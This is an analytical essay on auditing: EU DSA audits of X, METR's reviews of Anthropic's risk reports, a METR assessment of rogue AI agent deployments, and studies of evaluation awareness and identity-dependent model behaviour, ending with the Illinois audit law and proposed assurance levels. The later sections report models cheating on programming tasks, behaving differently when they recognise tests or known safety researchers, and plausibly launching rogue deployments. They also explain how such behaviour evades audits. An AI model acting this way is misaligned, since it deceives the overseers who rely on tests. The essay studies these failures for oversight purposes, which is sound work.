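| 39: Provide a searchable public archive of advertisements | Positive on one part, positive with comments on two | No conclusion | Breach |
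| 40.12: Give researchers access to public data | Positive | No conclusion | Breach |

FTI and the Commission both faulted X under Article 25.1, but for different reasons. In its summary, FTI criticised X for having no established process to find and remove deceptive designs. The Commission objected to a particular design, the blue checkmark, because it misled users about which accounts X had verified. Acting on FTI's finding would have helped X prevent future problems, but X could have improved its process and still kept the checkmark.

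Their disagreement over the advertising archive is more revealing, because FTI had found some of the same faults as the Commission. The law requires X to let people search the archive by several criteria at once and to let software retrieve the data through an application programming interface (API). FTI called the search output "overly challenging for the average user". When it tried the API, it got an error message denying it access. The Commission's own trials also failed, including one in February 2025.

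FTI treated these faults as room for improvement, but the Commission treated them as a breach. The law expressly requires an API, so FTI's failed test was a good reason for a negative conclusion. The search tool's faults were more open to dispute. X argued for a narrower reading of the law, and the Commission dropped one of its preliminary objections, about searches for users' own commercial posts.

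The Commission also had evidence that FTI does not appear to have gathered. For most of the required information, users could search for only one advertiser in one country at a time. Reports took 200 seconds to arrive, but the Commission bypassed the delay and received them in 15 seconds without errors. X's separate file of commercial posts listed every entry 57 times.

Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the French institute ISC-PIF, ran the best test of the archive. He searched it for advertisements that 151 users in France had seen between September 2023 and April 2024. He found 58% of a random sample of 250, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points if the advertisements were independent. In a separate sample from large advertisers, he found 5,768 of 11,045, or 52%. That sample excludes one advertiser whose advertisements were all missing, and including it lowers the share to 47%.

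An auditor who starts with entries in the archive can check their accuracy but will never notice a missing one. To test completeness, she has to start outside the archive, as Bouchaud did. FTI wrote in its summary that the archive complied with the rules on its contents, but the Commission found that it often lacked the advertisements themselves. Independent research exposed a failure that the audit had missed. Zornetta (2026) examines audits as one of several transparency tools in the Act.

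The disagreement over the archive stems partly from the evidence and partly from how FTI applied the law to the faults it found. Period and scope do not explain it, because Bouchaud's study falls almost entirely within FTI's audit year and FTI examined the same article of the Act. X cited the audit's conclusions in its defence, but the Commission still found a breach.

The Commission examined how X treated actual applicants for researcher data access. Until 9 November 2023, X offered researchers only its paid API and a general email address. It then introduced an application form and received 151 requests in two months, but approved none until 2024. The Commission objected that X interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly and banned researchers from using automated tools to collect public data.

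All of this began during FTI's audit year, and FTI reached a positive conclusion. Its summary covers requests from regulators and specially vetted researchers, but not this duty. An auditor could have tested X's compliance by drawing a random sample of rejected applications and comparing X's reasons with the conditions in the law.

BDO reached no conclusion on any of the three articles, so the decision could not contradict it. But the Commission's failed API trial in February 2025 took place during BDO's audit period, and BDO could have tried the API itself without knowing about the Commission's evidence.

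In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the archive and improve researchers' access. X has promised better search features and faster responses, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). TikTok had similar problems. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reports that TikTok made binding commitments to show advertisements in full and update its archive more quickly.

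The decision did not cover X's risk assessment or its efforts to reduce risks, so it neither confirms nor contradicts FTI's negative conclusions on those duties. Albert reported in December 2025 that the Commission was still investigating both areas.

### Other platforms and the second round

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. X was the only platform to receive a negative conclusion on the risk duties. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process and linked each risk to a response. At AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any feature already launched should have had one.

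The second round of reports appeared in late November 2025. Some auditors still made recommendations on the same duties as FTI. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists recommendations on Articles 27.1, 34.1 and 34.2. Under the Regulation, auditors make such recommendations only when their conclusion is negative or positive with comments, so for each of these duties, at least one Google service received one of those two conclusions.

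Only AliExpress and X changed auditors between the rounds. X had refused to follow FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the open investigation and uncertainty about the law. Albert suggests that X then chose an auditor it could expect to withhold judgement. This is plausible, but the evidence does not establish X's motive, and some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. The new auditor reached no conclusion on three of the points where FTI's conclusions had been negative, namely deceptive design and the two risk duties.

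Such changes make the overall trend hard to interpret. KPMG (2026), one of the main auditors, reports that positive results rose from 72% to 79% between the two rounds, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. It describes this as steady improvement, though it acknowledges that the Commission's investigations constrained auditors' conclusions. The remaining results in both rounds were all positive with comments, so the figures have no separate category for missing conclusions. If KPMG left these out, some of the apparent improvement could come from auditors declining to judge the most doubtful cases.

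The overall opinions are far more negative than the conclusions on individual duties. Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that in the second round 19 platforms received a negative opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and only Stripchat received a positive one without comments. Much of this contrast arises because one negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. If each conclusion had an independent 6% chance of being negative, a platform with 75 duties would have only about a 1% chance of receiving no negative conclusions. Some of the 19 negative opinions may also reflect missing conclusions, as BDO's did. To assess a particular platform, readers need to look at the conclusion on each duty and the tests behind it.

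## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

X's auditors had to judge the company's assessment of its own risks as one of many duties. METR, a research organisation, published reviews devoted solely to Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. Anthropic argues in these reports that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, and METR aims to establish whether the evidence supports that conclusion.

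### METR and the documents it reviews

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on course to lose control of them. According to its website, METR is funded mainly by donations and has taken no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Unlike a certifier or a platform's auditor, METR does not depend on the auditee for its fee, but it does depend on the auditee for access.

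Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is the first under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. It covers four risks: sabotage by AI models, automated research and development (R&D), the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of new ones. For each, Anthropic describes how the harm could arise, what its models can do and which safeguards it has, and rates the overall risk. METR's May review covers only the section on automated R&D. METR's two earlier reviews cover separate reports on sabotage, meaning a model misusing its access to an organisation's systems in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely.

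### What METR received

METR describes its most extensive questioning of Anthropic in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its own teams and sample data from earlier tests. METR also sent the company an "assurance checklist" of assumptions the report's argument depended on, such as that no training had quietly reduced a capability relevant to Anthropic's risk thresholds. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption, and to explain its answer.

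In one of its answers, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure could teach a model to leave its real reasons out. METR asked for details, which led Anthropic's own staff to investigate further. They found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and Anthropic revised parts of its report.

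METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into its newer models. Much of this evidence is inquiry, which the PCAOB ranks as the weakest type.

For the March review, METR received the unredacted report, another draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May it had an internal review, some results of Anthropic's checks for faster AI progress, the questions from a staff survey and summaries of the conversations that followed the survey.

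### Redactions, vetoes and second versions

METR also judges whether Anthropic was right to black out passages in its public reports. It considers four points:

- what kind of information the company removed, and how much
- whether the public reasons for removing it are accurate
- whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any redacted passage matters to METR's disagreements with the report.

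METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property, although one of these was only commercially sensitive. METR thought the company could publish some information from one redacted passage with little downside, but that none of the five redactions removed much that would help the public understand the risk.

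This check covers only Anthropic's redactions. METR did not assess whether the company should have published other information it had shared privately. That limit mattered in May, when there were no redactions to judge but the argument relied heavily on unpublished tests and an unpublished survey.

Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic also checked each review before publication, and in 2026 it could have vetoed either one. It vetoed neither, and the only change was to one minor point in the March review, which METR rephrased to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained its models. METR could tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed a veto. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive information but not block publication.

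Both 2026 reviews have two versions because Anthropic saw METR's criticisms in advance and changed its reports, or planned to. In the first version, METR judges the report it received, and in the second it takes the changes into account. METR (2026) recommends the first version. Each version has an appendix on the differences, but the second version's main text and ratings leave out faults that Anthropic had corrected or was expected to correct.

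### Anthropic's argument about automated research

In the section that METR reviewed in May, Anthropic considers what could happen if AI sped up research dramatically. One country might gain an overwhelming military lead, or AI models with dangerous goals might use new technology against people. The argument that this risk is currently very low has four steps:

1. Such a catastrophe becomes plausible when AI can automate nearly everything people do to advance research in key fields.
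2. AI research is the field that Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early indicator for the others.
3. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
4. The model was therefore far from automating research, and the risk was very low.

Anthropic lists five pieces of evidence about the model's abilities.

| Evidence | Result | Support for step 3 |
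|---|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test | 21.24 of 45 solved on average | Weak, because the test covers coding rather than research |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks | None, because the tasks were too easy to show a limit |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | 0.613 | None, because only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the level of an entry-level researcher |
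| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody believed that the model met the threshold | Direct, if the answers are reliable |
| Pace of progress across models | Roughly steady for a year | Indirect, and Anthropic has low confidence in it |

The second set of research tasks was the most direct measurement, but the model exceeded the limit meant to rule out the capability being tested. METR notes that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey.

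### Problems with the survey

Anthropic asked whether the model was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through long tasks).

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey's response options most strongly. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, the survey would have recorded 16 people who thought it unlikely. The chance of catastrophe could be lower than 40%, because a model that can do the work might still cause no harm, but Anthropic gives no figure for that chance and bases its conclusion on the model being unable to do the work. METR recommends an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people write any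 percentage.

The result also looked more unanimous in the report than in the original answers. At first, eleven employees chose the lowest option, three thought a replacement within three months was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Four of them then gave answers below 50%. The fifth never answered directly, but Anthropic still wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. An accurate summary would have been 15 negative answers and one missing.

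METR treats the miscounted answer as a significant issue and the follow-up as a minor one. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, the procedure was lopsided because Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied a higher risk, although some of the 11 may also have misunderstood the question.

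The survey's wording could also have influenced employees' answers. Its title included ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's policy that calls for stronger safeguards, and employees read in the introduction that their answers would help rule this level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considers this a minor issue and recommends neutral wording.

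METR also rates the small sample as a minor issue. By the formula behind the rule of three, 16 negative answers from a random sample would be consistent with up to about 17% of the staff disagreeing. A larger survey would lower that figure but would still measure only opinions. METR has run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and because of that experience it doubts that people can judge such effects accurately. It especially doubts that they can estimate the most a new model could achieve when they have hardly used it. It rates the unreliability of these judgments as a significant issue.

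The argument itself has two other significant problems. Step 2 is an assumption, because Anthropic gives no evidence that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as biology or cybersecurity, although METR thinks the assumption is probably right. Step 1 does not account for partial automation. Progress could still become dangerously fast if AI systems wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the research direction. There is a hint of this in the survey, where the median employee estimated that the model had doubled their productivity.

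### Why METR still agreed with the conclusion

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish this. METR's ratings in the updated review show how both judgements can be true.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
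| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

METR accepts the first and last claims but is unsure about the step that connects them. Its agreement comes from evidence outside Anthropic's report, mainly its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's original evidence. Similarly, the bank's auditor could reject a survey in which loan officers called the bank's model fair, and still clear that model because her own 300 pairs of applications showed no difference.

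Much of the outside evidence arrived only after Opus 4.6 was released. Months of public use can reassure people about that model, but they could not have informed the decision to release it, and they are little evidence about a more capable successor. The review excludes Claude Mythos Preview for this reason and because Anthropic's report covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

METR's severity ratings can also mislead readers, because they depend partly on what METR knows from outside the report and do not measure the quality of the argument alone. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. The review contains no critical issues, but METR writes that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the same issues as critical. A reader who skips this explanation could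 take the lack of critical issues to mean that the argument is nearly sound.

In the updated version, METR removed two issues because it expected Anthropic to correct them by disclosing the missing answer and adding that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding. With these changes, METR had no further objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence. The corrections make the description of the survey more accurate, but its 16 answers remain weak evidence.

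Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026. Webull (2026) reports that the company rated the risk from automated R&D as low. Anthropic did not believe AI had yet doubled the speed of its research, but it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were beginning to miss improvements in its models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the report but had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

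### The sabotage reviews of October 2025 and March 2026

METR's two reviews of the sabotage reports use nearly the same ratings, so a reader can compare them. The table uses the final version of each, because METR revised its October review as Anthropic improved the report.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Information | Significant gaps on two of nine routes to sabotage | Sufficient throughout |
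| Reasoning on the key claims | Significant issues with two of three | Significant issues with two of four |
| Reasoning on the routes to sabotage | No significant issues | Significant issues with three of eight |
| Basis for agreeing that the risk was very low | The evidence in Anthropic's report | The report, plus weeks of public use without major incidents |

Anthropic presented its evidence more fully in the second report but supported its conclusion less well, probably because the model had become more capable. In 2025, the company could argue that Opus 4 was too unreliable at complex tasks to carry out sabotage, and METR found that claim well supported. The argument for Opus 4.6 relied more on the alignment assessment, a set of tests for whether the model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

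METR doubted that these tests were sensitive enough. On its own programming tasks, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in five, though its procedures for the two models differed. METR did not regard the cheating as a sign of a hidden plan, but thought that the alignment assessment might have missed other misbehaviour too. It was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from the tests, and kept that rating after Anthropic revised the report.

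### METR's own risk assessment

A reviewer of a developer's argument mostly examines the risks and evidence that the developer chose to discuss. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR instead made its own argument about whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission.

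METR considered whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity for a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but lacked the means to make it hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months as models improved, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

| | May review of automated R&D | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
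| Who made the argument | Anthropic | METR |
| What METR examined | Anthropic's report, unpublished documents and answers, and results of tests that METR had run for other purposes | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and unpublished information about how the company used AI |
| Company's power over the text | Could veto publication | Could withhold its own unpublished information, but could not veto the report |
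| Way out for the company | Could block the review, though METR could disclose that one was under way | Could leave without public notice before approving the use of its information |

METR had more access and editorial independence here than in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but the companies kept considerable influence. The most serious limit is that a company could withdraw silently. If a fifth company had taken part, seen a damaging draft and withdrawn, readers would have seen a report on four companies and no sign of the fifth. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out from the published report. Employers in New York can similarly pay for a bias audit and then decline to post it.

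METR says it wanted to keep good relations with the companies, so it objected only to the more important redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor central to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between them. Readers therefore learn about the four companies as a group but cannot tell whether the risk was much higher at one of them.

The companies did not have to approve the final report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response.

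### Evaluation awareness

METR can choose its own question and test a company's best models, but its results still depend on the models behaving in tests as they do elsewhere. They may not do so if they recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025) reports that when Anthropic checked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for political flattery, the model objected to the set-up and told the testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* covers a study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, which found leading models surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

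Recognition alone does no harm to a test. The problem arises if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 2% of situations that it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. An auditor gives it 300 scenarios, and it recognises 270 of them. The chance that the other 30 all come out clean is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

so she will probably find no failures. By the rule of three she would put the failure rate below 1%, although it is 2% in real use. Only the 30 unrecognised scenarios tell her anything about real use, and 30 clean results support an upper limit of just 9.5%. If the model recognised all 300, the test would set no limit at all.

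Anthropic argued that generating new scenarios for each run reduces this problem. New scenarios prevent a model from memorising the test, but METR replied that they can still look artificial. Without knowing how often Opus 4.6 recognised the tests and how this changed its behaviour, METR considered the results "not very informative".

### An experiment with different users

In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce published an experiment on whether models respond differently to different people. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks while changing only the apparent user. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can show the model a user's email address, so the researchers supplied an address and a short note on the person's name and work.

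The study used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the US public. Including invented people at the same organisations helped separate the effect of an employer from that of a famous name. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade an assistant's answers, and respond to requests that might or might not be harmful.

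Compared with ordinary users, the well-known AI figures had small average effects:

- Claude's confidence that it would act as it had just said fell by 1.4 percentage points.
- Its estimated chance of solving a hard problem fell by 1.5 points.
- The grades it gave fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale.
- It reasoned before answering more often, by 4 points when predicting its own behaviour and 10 points on borderline requests.

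Invented people at the same organisations caused smaller shifts in the same direction on confidence and grades.

Some individuals had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Only 23 of the 280 identities were well-known AI safety researchers, but they accounted for eight of the ten largest overall effects. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that anyone had sought such treatment, and think it is almost certainly an unintended result of training.

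The pattern also appeared in models other than Claude. The researchers compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. When she appeared to be asking, 22 of the models reported lower confidence in their own behaviour, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. When the researchers repeated the full experiment on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, safety researchers again dominated the ranking, but Askell ranked only 45th. An auditor therefore cannot assume that an identity with little effect on one model will have little effect on another.

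Newer models also gave fewer signs of what they had noticed. GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, but their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. With older models, the auditor in the 300-scenario example could have searched the reasoning for signs of recognition and discarded the scenarios where they appeared. With the newest models, finding no such signs is weak evidence that the model noticed nothing.

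The experiment does not show that models hide dangerous behaviour from auditors, because it mostly measured statements and judgements rather than actions in important tasks. The researchers also chose the tasks after a pilot, keeping those on which identity seemed to matter. Several other tasks showed no effect. Most of these had fairly objective answers, such as whether a transcript showed a model cheating. Tests in which a model describes or rates itself are probably more vulnerable to this effect than tests with a checkable answer.

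An auditor should treat her own identity as one of the test conditions. If she logs in with an address from a known safety organisation, she may not see what a customer would. She could run the same cases under several identities, as Zhong and colleagues did, and report the differences. Tests that use only invented names could miss behaviour that only a real, recognisable person would trigger.

Changing the identity does not help if the task itself looks like a test. Krywko reports two views on this problem in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, an article prompted by a proposal to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's work when it does not expect to be watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and took part in the experiment, objects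 that such samples cannot reveal new problems before they occur. His objection is decisive for rare and catastrophic failures, because auditors cannot wait for one to turn up in a sample of real use. They still need artificial tests for these failures, and evidence that the model does not treat the tests differently from real use.

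## Mandatory audits of frontier AI developers in Illinois and proposed levels of assurance

From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the results. By contrast, Anthropic chose to let METR review its risk reports, and in 2026 it could have blocked the reviews. SB 315 passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. California and New York also regulate these developers, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither state's law requires such an audit.

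The Illinois law is fairly clear about what the auditor must determine, but much less clear about how thoroughly she must investigate. The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues proposed six months before the law was signed help to show how much the resulting audits could differ.

### Which developers and risks the law covers

The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model must undergo audits if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the developers covered. A start-up with revenue of $300 million that trained a frontier model would have to report serious incidents but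 would not need an audit.

The law is about catastrophic risk. A catastrophe must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
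- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes the bank's loan model and a chatbot that encourages self-harm. It might also exclude a model that carried out 200,000 separate frauds of $10,000 each, because the $2 billion in losses would not come from a single incident.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks or neglect the harms that affect people most. CDT gives the example of New York City's law on hiring tools, which it considers too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Illinois had reasons to concentrate on catastrophes, which could be far worse than a biased hiring tool, but a favourable audit under the Illinois law will reveal almost nothing about a chatbot's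 everyday harms.

### What the auditor has to determine

The Illinois Act limits the audit to compliance with Section 10. The auditor does not have to check compliance with the 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents or the protections for whistleblowers, which are in other sections. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations.

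Under Section 10, a large developer must:

- write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own rules for managing catastrophic risk
- review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising its risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months
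- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, and the security of unreleased models. The law does not set the thresholds or an acceptable level of risk. The auditor therefore has to judge whether the developer followed its framework, but not whether the framework is good enough.

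Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model can break into 8 of 10 simulated company networks without help. A new model breaks into 6, and the developer releases it without those safeguards. The auditor repeats the test, gets the same result and finds that the developer complied. She does not have to consider whether the threshold should have been 5. Now suppose a second model breaks into only one network, but the developer tested an early version after promising in its framework to test the final one. The auditor would have to report this if she considered it material, even though the second model is probably much safer than the first.

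One of the ten subjects the framework must cover comes close to the question of adequacy. The developer must describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The developer carries out this review itself. The auditor can check that the review took place and followed the framework, but the law does not require her to repeat it.

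This arrangement gives developers a reason to promise little and to set vague thresholds rather than precise ones, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks. Publication offers some protection, since outsiders can compare frameworks and criticise weak ones. Auditors could also point out vague wording, although the law calls for recommendations only on improving the developer's policies and processes for ensuring compliance.

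The ban on misleading statements could also require the auditor to examine evidence of what a model can do. If a developer announces that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, she would probably need such evidence to decide whether the statement is materially false. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that tested carefully but turned out to be wrong would still comply. The auditor would therefore have to judge the quality of the developer's tests, much as METR did with Anthropic's survey.

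The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The law defines neither term, so one auditor might treat a risk assessment finished two days after a model's release as a minor delay, while another might treat it as a violation of the most important rule.

The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The framework and audit duties both start on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who began that month could examine the design of the new controls but would have little evidence of how they worked. The law does not specify when the audit must be finished or what period it must cover. The first audits will probably be most useful if they start late in 2028.

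### Access, redactions and penalties

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for her work, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. The developer can require her to read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes or make copies. Refusing access is itself a breach of Section 10, which she can report.

The law does not mention access to models. A model might count as "materials", and an auditor who must judge a claim about what a model can do has a good argument that testing the model is necessary. But the permitted restrictions, such as those on copying and removing materials, suggest that legislators were thinking mainly of documents.

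Casper and colleagues warned about audits in which the auditor can query a model but sees nothing else. CDT (2025) cited their paper in comments to a California working group on AI to support giving evaluators information about training and deployment. Illinois guarantees auditors access to much of this information. But if a developer gives an auditor only documents, the auditor cannot run even a black-box test on a model the developer uses only internally.

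Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify each one as far as those concerns allow. The state also gets a redacted copy, and the developer can make the same redactions even when the attorney general or the state's emergency management agency requests the report.

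This is a serious weakness, because a regulator usually needs the details that a company would most like to hide. If the auditor finds that anyone with an employee's password could copy an unreleased model, the developer has good reason to withhold the finding from the public, but withholding it from the state makes it harder for the state to act. The next year's auditor provides a partial check. She can read the unredacted report and has to consider whether the redactions were necessary, because the rules on redactions are part of Section 10, but by then the password problem could be more than a year old.

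Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines apply to a developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, fails to report a serious incident or doesn't follow its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first fine is at most 0.2% of that. Bad publicity could cost such a company more if the redacted report contains enough for the public to understand what went wrong.

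### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their scale AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The table shows how the audits differ.

| Level | Scope and time | Access | Reliance on the company's statements | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, usually for a few weeks | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Heavy: auditors take most statements at face value | In three weeks of testing, the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
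| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months | Grey-box access; internal safety documents; samples of training logs; records of computing use; interviews across departments | Lower: auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather, but assume that their samples are representative and nobody is deceiving them | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this model |
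| AAL-3, high | All of the company's activities, for several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any system or decision | Low: auditors check every important claim, but assume that the monitoring works | The company carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, continuously | Records that reveal tampering; checks on the computer chips; unannounced inspections by several teams | Almost none: the audit should work even if the company tries to cheat | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

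The assurance levels differ partly in how well they prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors. An auditor makes such an error when her conclusion is correct for the part she examined but doesn't hold for the company as a whole. For example, she might find a public chatbot well protected while staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. She might also test a system and miss a later change that lets it send emails. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. The public product may also be secure while the model's parameters are not, in which case a thief could steal them and run the model without any safeguards.

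At AAL-1, the auditor can rule out few of these errors. Her conclusion applies to one system for a short time and provides little information about the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some standards in other fields would not count such work as an audit, but they consider it better than leaving companies to assess themselves.

At AAL-2, she can detect carelessness and some selective reporting, because she repeats a sample of the company's own tests. Her success depends on the size of the sample. Suppose a developer ran 200 safety tests and misreported 10 of them. If the auditor repeats 20 tests chosen at random, the chance that she picks none of the misreported ones is

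C(190, 20) / C(200, 20) ≈ 0.34

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tests from *n*. About one time in three, she would find nothing wrong. She also has to find out about all 200 tests. If the developer gave her a list of 190 that left out the ten misreported ones, she could repeat every test on the list and still miss the problem.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

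### Why the two highest levels are not yet feasible

To conclude that a company has no secret models, an auditor needs to account for its computing power. She would compare what its chips could have done with the training and other work in its records. The comparison has to be very precise. Suppose a company's data centres can perform 3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months and its records account for 97% of them. The missing 3% is 9 × 10²⁵ operations, almost enough to train a frontier model as Illinois defines it. Idle chips, failed runs and poor record-keeping could easily explain such a gap, so the auditor could not tell whether the company was hiding a model.

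Brundage and colleagues call this kind of accounting technically difficult. An AAL-3 auditor would also need cryptographic evidence of how the company trained its models and software that detects important changes automatically. Someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor, and few such arrangements exist. Secure computing environments that protect both the model and the auditor's tests might solve part of the access problem. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

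AAL-4 is harder because auditors can no longer trust the equipment. They would need ways to confirm which chips are running and what they are doing, and might have to take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Several teams that share no tools or suppliers would check the same facts independently, and would be able to inspect buildings at short notice. Brundage and colleagues compare this with verifying an arms control treaty, and expect governments would have to take part.

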